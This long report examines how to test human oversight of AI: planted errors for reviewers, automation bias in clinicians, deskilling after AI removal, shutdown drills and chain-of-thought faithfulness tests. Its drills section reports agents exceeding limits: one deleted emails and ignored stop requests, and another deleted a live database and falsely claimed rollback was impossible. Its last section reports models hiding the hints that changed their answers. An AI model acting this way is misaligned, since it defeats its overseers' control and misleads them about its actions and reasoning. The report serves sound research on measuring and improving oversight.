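| Made some check beyond the compulsory one | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. An activity log would have recorded extra checking in 92% of attempts, but only 39% ended with working code. In five attempts, the participant produced the evidence but misread it.

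Participants' confidence didn't help identify missed defects either. In 34 of the 43 attempts that left the defect in place, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time was more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the difference must be time spent on repairs, so slower reviewers wouldn't necessarily find more. Successful attempts also had a larger share of time without typing, which fits with people stopping to read and think but could easily look like idleness in an activity log.

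Better displays can make reviewers more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) introduced an interface that spelled out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but the interface had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. A company that only asked its reviewers whether they liked the interface would probably have judged it a success.

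### Wrong advice from a system people trust

Unlike coding agents, which ask for permission, medical AI usually offers an opinion. Automation bias is easiest to study when researchers deliberately make that opinion wrong.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) is still a standard reference. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for describing breast images. The radiologists saw a suggested category for each mammogram, apparently from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table combines the study's accuracy figures with group sizes from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the society that published the study.

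| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These drops are very large, but they aren't estimates of what happens in a clinic. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) points out that the AI was simulated, that it erred far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the readings. The radiologists also always saw a suggestion, so the drops combine the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones.

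An eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes measured the harm more directly. Ten British breast-screening readers assessed 60 examinations both with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Omissions like these are especially hard for an overseer to catch because there is no wrong suggestion to disagree with.

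*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in which training did not remove the problem. All of them had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the group with unaltered advice, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases where both had unaltered advice, the loss on the other three averaged 28 points.

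About 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no group of untrained physicians, so, as Sánchez notes, it shows that this training was not enough, but not that it was useless.

Sánchez also cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy to a similar extent in both cases. If this result holds generally, part of what looks like automation bias is ordinary deference to advice, and a second opinion from a confident colleague would carry the same risk.

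### An AI that gets worse while doctors use it

An overseer should catch single errors and also notice when the system as a whole has stopped working, because somebody then has to switch it off. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested both abilities in 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students.

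Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. The researchers told them that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited its recommendations so that 90% were correct in the first block of ten sounds, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the fourth. As a further clue, the picture on the screen in the last block came from a different recording than the sound.

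Average accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so participants accepted 42% of them. If an overseer had copied every recommendation, their accuracy would have fallen from 90% to zero, and if they had ignored them all, it would not have changed. Half the participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, and the accuracy of those first answers did not decline significantly.

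Their oversight was therefore real, but it wasn't a reliable safeguard. Schlicker and colleagues suggest two possible standards for success. The first is that people and AI together should do better than the AI alone, and the second is that they should do no worse than people alone. In the first block, the participants didn't meet the first standard, because the AI would have scored higher without them. In the other three blocks, they met the first standard but not the second. The first standard is very lenient when the AI is bad. A doctor who overrode an AI that was always wrong in just one case out of ten would meet it.

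Few participants realised that the system was failing. After the experiment, 12.5% mentioned declining reliability unprompted, and 37.5% reported it when the researchers asked whether the system had changed. They had plenty of evidence. Over ten cases, a doctor who is right 80% of the time, and whose errors are unrelated to the AI's, would disagree on average between two and three times with a system that is 90% accurate, and eight times with one that is always wrong.

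Participants who judged first could see those disagreements directly. Judging first is a form of cognitive forcing, a technique that makes people think a case through before a machine can influence them. The researchers expected it to help, but in the last block the group that judged first scored 52%, and the group that saw the recommendation first scored 65%. With 24 people in each group and widely varying scores, a rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of judging first runs from 27 points worse to 2 points better. The data therefore don't establish that judging first does harm, but they make a large benefit in that block unlikely.

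Schlicker and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. Participants' confidence in their own first answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI, although those answers were as accurate as before. They had heard that the system was 96% accurate, so they may have taken each disagreement as a sign that they were wrong themselves.

Other evidence favours judging first. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians who saw an AI's suggestion before forming their own view were more likely to defer to it. Both findings could be right. Judging first may keep the AI from shaping a doctor's initial opinion, but not stop the doctor from abandoning a correct opinion after seeing the AI's suggestion. Even then, a record of first answers would show a hospital how often that happened.

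The decline was fast and few real systems are wrong every time, so a subtler or fluctuating fault might have produced different results. The fixed order of the blocks could also have affected the results, but fatigue is an unlikely explanation for the drop because the unassisted answers held up.

Seeing patients' outcomes doesn't necessarily correct a physician's false belief about an AI system. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) showed 105 physicians 60 fictitious patients. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and half barely sensitive. The labels meant nothing, because the drug raised the chance of recovery from 20% to 70% in both groups. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

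The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct answer was 50 for both. Their own choices had made the labels look accurate. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 48% of the others, only because more of the first group got the drug. They also left only about 3 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, so they could barely compare treated and untreated patients in that group.

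In a second experiment with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered whether or not they received it. The physicians still rated its effectiveness at 68 for one group and 47 for the other. Vinas and colleagues urge caution about applying this to real care, where doctors know much more about their patients and have good reasons to follow tested classifications. But anyone who uses a system's recommendations to decide which cases to examine could fool themselves in the same way.

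### What three missed errors show

Planted errors can also test a particular overseer, such as the warehouse manager. Suppose the owner plants three errors among the agent's proposals, and the manager misses them all. The manager may be like the average tester in Anthropic's experiment, who catches 13.6%, or may be an attentive reviewer who catches 90%. The probabilities of three misses are

0.864³ ≈ 0.645 for the first, and 0.1³ = 0.001 for the second.

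The result is about 645 times as probable if the manager is the weak reviewer. Even an owner who had been 99% sure that the manager was attentive should now think it about 87% likely that the manager is not. The other possible results are less dramatic:

| Errors caught out of three | Probability if the reviewer catches 13.6% | Probability if the reviewer catches 90% | Which reviewer it favours |
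|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.645 | 0.001 | The weak one, 645 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.305 | 0.027 | The weak one, 11 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.048 | 0.243 | The attentive one, 5 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.003 | 0.729 | The attentive one, 290 to 1 |

The ratio of 645 from three tests depends on several assumptions, most importantly that the planted errors resemble real ones. Suppose the owner plants unusually subtle errors, and an attentive manager who catches 90% of ordinary errors catches only 30% of these. That manager would miss all three with a probability of 0.343. If the weak reviewer's rate stayed the same, the ratio would fall to less than 2. Blatant errors, such as glaring misprints, can instead make a weak reviewer look attentive. In the programming experiment, the share of silent defects that participants fixed ranged from 8% in one task to 75% in another, so an experimenter could get very different results depending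 on the task chosen.

The calculation also treats the three misses as independent. If the manager had a fever that afternoon and would have missed any error, the three misses count as only one, and the ratio is 0.864 / 0.1, or about 9. Spreading the tests over several weeks would help. The owner has also considered only two kinds of reviewer. A reviewer who catches half of all errors would miss three in a row 12.5% of the time, and the weak reviewer is only about five times as likely to do so. Three planted errors can be enough to distinguish an excellent reviewer from a terrible one, but many more are needed to distinguish a good reviewer from a mediocre one.

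### How far the experiments apply to real work

Participants in experiments may not try as hard as people whose own data are at risk. One programmer told Dissanayake and colleagues that the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would have checked a serious one more. Anthropic's testers also faced no real harm and were not guarding their own projects. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which ought to make people more careful, and they met a dangerous command in every session, while users who go for months without one have less reason to look.

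Surveys of people at work suggest that the inattention also occurs outside the laboratory. *From Delegation to Action Approval* asked 203 developers how they use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, did this more often than developers who knew of none. Together with the 97% approval rate in everyday use, these results make it plausible that real users miss a lot, but the 13.6% figure is not an estimate of how much they miss.

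Reviewers sometimes miss errors because the screen doesn't show what they would be approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and attributed 31 of them partly to approval prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, for example, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. An owner who wants to fix the problem, and not just find out whether errors get through, needs to know if the screen is the cause, because even a disciplined reviewer will keep missing errors on an uninformative screen. Anthropic describes its planted commands as clearly dangerous, so the screen is a weaker excuse for any that reviewers missed.

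More than a third of the participants in the heart-sound study were students, and nearly half reported no professional experience. Schlicker and colleagues reached the same conclusions after controlling for work experience and self-rated skill. In other studies, expertise did help. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions about twice as often as the others, and advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects, compared with 17% for beginners. These comparisons rest on five radiologists and on groups of six and seven programmers. They suggest that experts are better overseers, but the experts still missed around half of the planted errors.

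Overseers can also learn that they are being tested. After seeing their results, one programmer suspected "a trap in the questions" and checked the next round more thoroughly. Such suspicion, along with practice, probably contributed to the jump from 28% to 51%. Participants made extra checks about as often as before, but aimed and interpreted them better.

Reviewers' alertness after a visible failure may not last. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. If the effect is real, a company could use planted errors to keep its reviewers alert as well as to measure them. But the measurement would be valid only if reviewers couldn't tell planted errors from real ones. If the planted errors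 have a recognisable style, reviewers will learn to catch those, and the company will record an excellent score while real errors get through. Planted errors are harder to recognise when they copy faults the system has actually made and appear at varying times.

### Handing the review to a classifier

Anthropic's results are a strong argument for using a classifier to spot dangerous commands. A program doesn't become less careful after reviewing 50 prompts. It is also easier to test than a person, since engineers can plant thousands of errors after every update, and the tests won't make it more alert unless someone has trained it on them.

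But detection is only one part of oversight. When a classifier takes over, the user sees fewer of the agent's actions and has fewer chances to learn how the agent tends to behave. Someone else then has to understand what the classifier lets through, why, and what changing its rules would do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites an analysis of existing tools which found that they often make users choose between repeated approvals and an opaque automated review. It also cites a benchmark in which automated permission systems missed some cases of agents exceeding their authority when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous.

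Anthropic builds both the Claude Code agent and its classifier, and it reported most of the measurements itself. An outside safety company, Apollo Research, attacked the classifier with synthetic cases, and Anthropic's improvements then cut the miss rate on those cases from 12% to 7%. A customer's administrators have some control because they can add rules about what the classifier must never allow, or turn it off. But even with all of that control, they might still be unable to predict which harmful action will get through next.

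The 89% also applies only to commands that the experimenters thought of and swapped into the prompts. It doesn't show how well the classifier would catch harmful actions that the agent came up with, and a classifier built on a similar model may share the agent's blind spots. To find out, a customer could keep a private collection of harmful actions from its own incidents, plant them regularly, and have someone on its staff predict beforehand which ones the classifier would miss. If those predictions were no better than chance, nobody there would understand the classifier, even if it worked well.

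Users still review some actions. Claude Code returns to manual approval after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session, and Anthropic recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Users therefore get the rare and difficult cases, perhaps with less practice than before. Unlike the silent defects in the programming experiment, though, repeated blocks give users a visible warning.

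AI could also direct a person's attention instead of replacing it. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with ChatGPT recommendations, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on the average rating given by three language models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

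The physicians' improved scores are a gain for patients if the improvement carries over to practice. But they don't show whether the physicians looked harder because of the light or simply followed it, since both would raise their scores whenever the light was right. To find out, researchers would have to plant errors in the lights as well, showing green beside a wrong diagnosis and red beside a correct one.

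## Tests that take the AI away or order it to stop

Switching off the physicians' traffic light would help show whether it had made them think harder or they had merely followed it. In the warehouse, the owner could turn the software off for a day to see whether the staff can still get the parcels out. The reports and approvals don't show this, because they look the same either way.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which followed 10,419 users of the programming site Codeforces, describes the same problem among programmers. Someone who uses AI instead of practising can produce AI-assisted work identical to that of someone who uses it to practise better, although only the second has become more skilled. Contests where AI is banned help to tell the two apart.

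A test that takes the AI away can show whether people still have the knowledge to judge its work or take it over, provided that the test covers the right skills. This is narrower than testing oversight. An accountant who can't do long division without a calculator may still be good at spotting a false invoice, and a clerk who can run the warehouse by hand may have no idea what the software will do next.

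### Doctors on days without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. As part of a trial, the AI switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 795 unassisted examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

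The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% afterwards on days without it. That is a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The Norwegian study counted patients with a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so its percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

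| Doctors | Before AI | With AI on | With AI off, after introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Polish study was not randomised. The number of examinations nearly doubled between the two periods, partly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Detection rates also fell most at the centres where they had been highest, as one would expect if those earlier rates had been partly luck. But after adjusting for age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 0.69 times their earlier level (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). For the experienced Norwegians, the odds ratio was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12), which is compatible with no loss or a modest one.

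Timing may explain part of the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, but the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. A temporary loss would matter less to a hospital that gives up AI for good than to one that has to switch it off in an emergency, because doctors would be at their worst in the first days. Experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

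The Polish figures also show how a test can mislead if nobody measured performance before the AI was introduced. The doctors had done at least as well before they had the AI as they later did with it. A hospital that only compared days with and without AI in early 2022 would have seen detection rates of 25.3% and 22.4%, and credited the AI with an improvement.

### Programmers questioned without their assistant

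The doctors already had the skill they might lose, but newcomers who work with AI from the start may never acquire it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks that required Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. All then took a quiz on Trio without AI. The quiz tested debugging, reading code and understanding concepts, which are skills a reviewer of AI-written code needs. It left out writing code, where syntax mistakes are easy to fix by looking them up.

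The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, whose fellows programme supported the work. The gap was widest on debugging. The AI group would have looked better to anyone judging by output, because all of its members finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people in the other group ran out of time.

How participants used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Four had it write everything and averaged 39% on the quiz. Two others also had it write the code but then asked questions until they understood it, and they averaged 86%. The two groups' submissions would have looked much the same, so the code was nearly useless as evidence of comprehension. These groups are tiny, though, and the participants chose their own approach, so the two who asked questions may already have been better programmers.

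Three other experiments tested people on programs they had just produced. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 students built a variant of tic-tac-toe for the web, using either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. Students who used the agent produced more accurate programs in less time, but did much worse on questions about what their code contained and how it worked. Among students who used the agent, those with little background knowledge submitted programs as accurate as those of stronger students, but understood their code less well.

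The students then had to add features without the agent. Its former users did slightly better, but they had started with better programs. When Balepur and colleagues accounted for that, the chatbot's users did better. A warehouse could likewise pass a one-day withdrawal test because the software had left the shelves in good order, whether or not its staff understood enough to work without it.

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, planted faults in the programs of 35 students, academics and professional developers. On average, participants found 11% more faults in code they had written than in code they had generated, and finished 20% faster. Comprehension was significantly lower among those who had relied heavily on the AI and engaged little with the task. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) found a larger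 gap in recall, though recalling a line of a program does not show that someone understands the program. Straight after the task, 85% of students who had worked alone could accurately recall a line of their program, compared with 48% of those who had used AI.

Not every study finds harm. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), people who had AI help scored 3.22 out of 4 on a quiz about code, and people without it scored 3.23. Both groups did well, which left little room for a difference to appear. The study also tested help with understanding code, which may do less harm than having an AI write the code, since the person still has to read it.

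Some of what looks like lost skill when AI is taken away may be people giving up sooner. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave people fraction problems with an AI assistant and removed it without warning before the last three. In the first experiment, people who had used the AI solved 57% of those three problems, against 74% for people who had never had it, and skipped almost twice as many. But the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems, and the AI had helped weaker participants avoid exclusion. When the researchers instead based exclusion on a test taken before anyone had AI, the gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

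Forgetting is unlikely to explain the drop, since people don't forget how to add fractions in 15 minutes. In the second experiment, the drop was concentrated among people who said they had mostly asked the AI for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. People were not randomly assigned to ask for answers or hints, but the groups had done similarly well on the initial test.

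### Keeping overseers in practice

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising AI agents weakens the abilities that supervision requires. Users have to pursue a goal while judging whether each of the agent's steps is safe, and the agent produces material faster than anyone can read it. They cope by taking shortcuts, such as assuming the agent will follow its plan. With less practice at the underlying work, they also become worse at noticing when a shortcut has failed.

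The argument is plausible, but the evidence from colonoscopy does not show that oversight always degrades the overseer. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for someone to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise while a plan is under way.

They propose some remedies for developers and others for the organisations that use agents. Developers could have users record their own view before they see the agent's, ask them at critical moments what an approval assumes, and request approval only for decisions that need human judgement. Organisations could plant errors, limit the length of shifts, and make sure that reviewers gain nothing from approving. They could also have staff regularly do the work without AI, or rotate them between working with AI and without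 it.

Regular unaided work provides both practice and a measurement, but it may not be enough. The Polish doctors did almost half of their examinations without AI after it arrived, and their unaided detection rate still fell. In the heart-sound experiment, recording one's own view first also didn't help when the AI got worse. Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several measures but concede that some have drawbacks. For example, tracking how quickly staff approve things is a form of workplace surveillance.

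### Halting, reversing, replacing and working by hand

An overseer's skill is of little use if they can't make the system stop. "Shutting down" an AI system can involve four different abilities: halting any further action, reversing what the system has already done, replacing it with another system, and having people do the job by hand. An organisation may have one of these abilities without the others, so each needs its own drill.

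| Ability | Drill in the warehouse | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | Order a stop in the middle of a large but harmless job | Time until the last action, and the number of actions after the order |
| Reverse | Let the agent change a copy of the stock records, then restore them without its help | Share of records restored correctly, and time taken |
| Replace | Run another supplier's software on the company's own data | Days until it works, and what is missing |
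| Work by hand | Run a shift with the agent off | Parcels shipped and errors made |

An order to stop can fail even when the user knows what is going wrong. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, set an agent called OpenClaw to work on her email. According to TechBriefly (2026), she had told it to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to". It deleted more than 200 messages. In a post that PC Gamer reproduces, Yue wrote that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was running on. She published screenshots of the stop messages it had ignored, according to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*.

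Yue's messages were requests, which could work only if the agent processed and followed them. Ending the program or cutting the power doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. A drill should therefore use the device that the overseer would actually have, and test the cut-off separately from the request.

The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, which gave Yue false confidence. She believes that the much larger real inbox triggered compaction, in which an agent condenses the earlier part of its working text to make room for more and can lose an instruction. If she is right, no number of successes on the small inbox would have revealed the problem. A halt drill has to be about as large as the real job.

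How quickly a stop takes effect also matters. If an agent makes two changes a second and the stop takes 90 seconds to work, the agent will make 180 more changes. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether someone can reverse them.

A case from July 2025 shows why nobody should take an agent's word on whether a rollback is possible. The software investor Jason Lemkin reported on X that Replit's coding agent had deleted a live database during a freeze, when he had told it to change nothing. The agent then told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked. An organisation that had rehearsed a restoration would already have known that it could recover the data.

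These two users' accounts of their own mishaps don't show how often agents ignore instructions, partly because the news rarely covers agents that stop when told to.

### Fields that rehearse

Aviation had to deal with fading skills decades before AI agents arrived. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration reported an increase in errors when pilots flew by hand, and encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often on ordinary flights in suitable conditions. Pilots also practise rare failures in simulators, where mistakes harm no one. Hospitals could do the same by having doctors examine low-risk patients without AI and practise difficult cases on recorded examinations.

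Electricity companies prepare for total blackouts even though they can't rehearse the full recovery. Most power stations need outside electricity to start up, so operators rely on a few "black start" units that can start on their own. Reliability rules in North America require operators to test each of these units at least once every three years by starting it without outside supply and using it to energise part of the network. Operators don't black out a region to practise the remaining steps, so they check and rehearse them mainly with simulations. A company that can't switch off all its AI systems at once could likewise shut them down one at a time and simulate shutting them all down together.

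The closest model for replacing a supplier is the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. It requires banks and other financial firms to have exit plans for the technology services that support their critical functions. The plans must let firms move a service and its data to another provider or back in-house without disrupting their business. Firms must test the plans "sufficiently" and review them periodically. A bank could interpret "sufficiently" to mean a meeting in which managers talk through the plan, or a weekend spent running a service elsewhere. Only running the service elsewhere would reveal problems such as a file that won't open without the old supplier's software.

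If a company follows its exit plan and replaces an AI model because of a dangerous blind spot, the new supplier's model may have the same one, since capable models tend to make similar mistakes. A replacement drill should include the cases that the old model got wrong.

### When stopping costs too much

A company could pass all of these drills and still have a stop button that nobody would dare to press. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that overseers be able to stop a high-risk system, but a button meets that requirement even if using it would put the company out of business.

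A simple calculation shows how dependence weakens control. Suppose a warning suggests that the warehouse software has a fault, which would cost L if it is real and the software keeps running. Stopping to investigate costs C and prevents the loss. If p is the probability that the fault is real, stopping is worthwhile when

p > C / L

Suppose L, the loss that a stop would prevent if there is a fault, is €10 million. While the warehouse still has staff who can run it by hand, a stop might cost €50,000, so the owner should stop whenever the probability of a fault exceeds 0.5%. After those staff have left, a stop might cost €4 million, and the threshold rises to 40%. The stop button works as reliably as before, but the owner would now be right to ignore a warning that is 30% likely to be true.

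Competition raises C further, because customers who leave during a stop may not return. In Christiano's scenario, a country that unilaterally shut down its AI systems would become militarily irrelevant. Requiring all competitors to stop together would reduce this part of C, and so would being able to stop one section of a system at a time. Neither would help a company that no longer has anyone to do the work in the AI's place.

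The best evidence that a company can tolerate stopping its AI system is that it has done so on a doubtful warning. A company that has halted its system three times in a year and found nothing wrong twice can probably tolerate stopping, since it would otherwise have been unlikely to act on those warnings. A company with no false alarms may have an excellent system, or it may be waiting until it is certain something is wrong before it stops.

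People can become reluctant to work without AI even when there is no emergency. The evaluation group METR (2026) paid software developers $50 an hour to work on tasks they chose, and decided at random which tasks they could use AI for. A growing share of developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI, and one completed none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. Lower pay probably contributed, since developers in an earlier round got $150 an hour. The refusals show that developers dislike working without AI, not that they can't, but they also mean that tests that take AI away increasingly miss the people who depend on it most.

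### What drills cost and whether to announce them

One of METR's developers avoided submitting tasks that took two hours with AI and would have taken 20 without it. A drill on such a task would add 18 hours of work. In medicine, a drill may harm patients. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 39.5% of patients with AI and 31.9% before they had it. If the AI caused that difference, switching it off for 100 patients would leave about eight with a polyp that the doctor would otherwise have found. Running the drill on recorded examinations avoids this harm, although doctors may behave differently when there is no patient in the room.

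Announcing a drill makes it safer and cheaper but lets people prepare. Warehouse managers who know the date can clear the backlog and hire temporary staff. Suppose a team that can manage without the software passes 95% of announced drills and 85% of surprise ones, while a team that can't passes 70% and 10%.

| Result | Likelihood ratio, announced | Likelihood ratio, surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0.95 / 0.70 ≈ 1.4 | 0.85 / 0.10 = 8.5 |
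| Fail | 0.05 / 0.30 ≈ 0.17 | 0.15 / 0.90 ≈ 0.17 |

With these invented figures, passing an announced drill proves little, but failing one counts against the team as much as failing a surprise drill. So it makes sense to start with an announced drill, fix whatever goes wrong, and move on to surprise drills once the team passes. The owner can tell staff that a drill will happen sometime in the quarter, and exclude the week before Christmas.

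When Oertel and colleagues tested comprehension, they did not tell participants beforehand that they would have to find faults, because participants who knew might have studied their code unusually closely. The surprise works only once per person, so warehouse staff will expect the second drill.

Whoever runs the drill also has to make sure that nobody is still using the AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After stricter instructions, about 25% still did. The researchers moved to another recruitment platform, where they could check recordings of participants' screens.

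## Tests of whether explanations convey how a model works

Drills show whether people can manage without an AI system, but staff could pass every drill without understanding how the system works. Overseers get most of that understanding from explanations, which may come from a colleague, from the model itself, or from a researcher who has studied the model's internal computations. An explanation can seem clear and convincing even if it is wrong, so overseers need tests that such an explanation would fail.

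### The feeling of understanding

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil studied how well people think they understand everyday objects such as zippers and can openers. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later article on the topic, describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated their understanding of 48 items. For four of these items, they wrote a step-by-step account of the mechanism, in which each step had to cause the next. They also answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and finally rated their understanding again.

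People rated their understanding of a mechanism lower after trying to explain it. Rozenblit and Keil named their initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, procedures such as cooking pasta, or facts such as capital cities. According to *Effect of asking questions and providing knowledge on attitudes toward organic foods*, they attributed the illusion to a lack of practice, since people rarely have to explain how things work and so rarely notice that they can't.

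Another possible cause is that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour, as *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests. A warehouse manager who uses the software skilfully every day could sincerely make this mistake. Easy access to answers may add to the confusion. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may believe they know whatever they can quickly look up with a search engine or an AI system, and predicts that this illusion will grow as access gets easier.

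An overseer's feeling of being well informed is weak evidence that they understand the system. Suppose 95% of managers who understand their software say they do, and 80% of those who don't understand it say the same. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.8, or about 1.2. Asking the manager to write out the mechanism, as Rozenblit and Keil did, is a better test and takes only a few minutes, but the manager could still copy the steps from the weekly report.

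### Whether the reasoning mentions what changed the answer

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what actually led the model to its answer. Researchers can't read this off directly, so they introduce an influence that they know about. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. Then they ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches from A to C, the hint probably caused the change, and they check whether the chain of thought acknowledges it. The faithfulness rate is

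(changed answers where the reasoning acknowledges the hint) / (all answers that changed to match the hint)

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) used six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they did so more often but still mentioned it less than 2% of the time. These figures come from *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which repeated the test on 12 newer or comparable open-weight models. Those models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of 10,276 changed answers.

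The rate at which a model acknowledges hints determines how much an overseer can infer when its reasoning mentions no outside influence. If the model acknowledges a hint in a fraction f of the cases where the hint affects its answer, and never claims to have relied on a hint that didn't, its reasoning is 1 / (1 − f) times as likely to mention no hint when none affected the answer as when one did.

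| Model | Acknowledged the hint | How many times as likely silence is without an influence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tested by Chen and colleagues | 25% | 1.3 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash, tested by Young | 39.7% | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1, tested by Young | 74.8% | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, tested by Young | 89.9% | 9.9 |

An innocent-looking chain of thought gives little reassurance about the first two models, but it is fairly good evidence that the last model's answer had no hidden influence, at least none resembling the hints.

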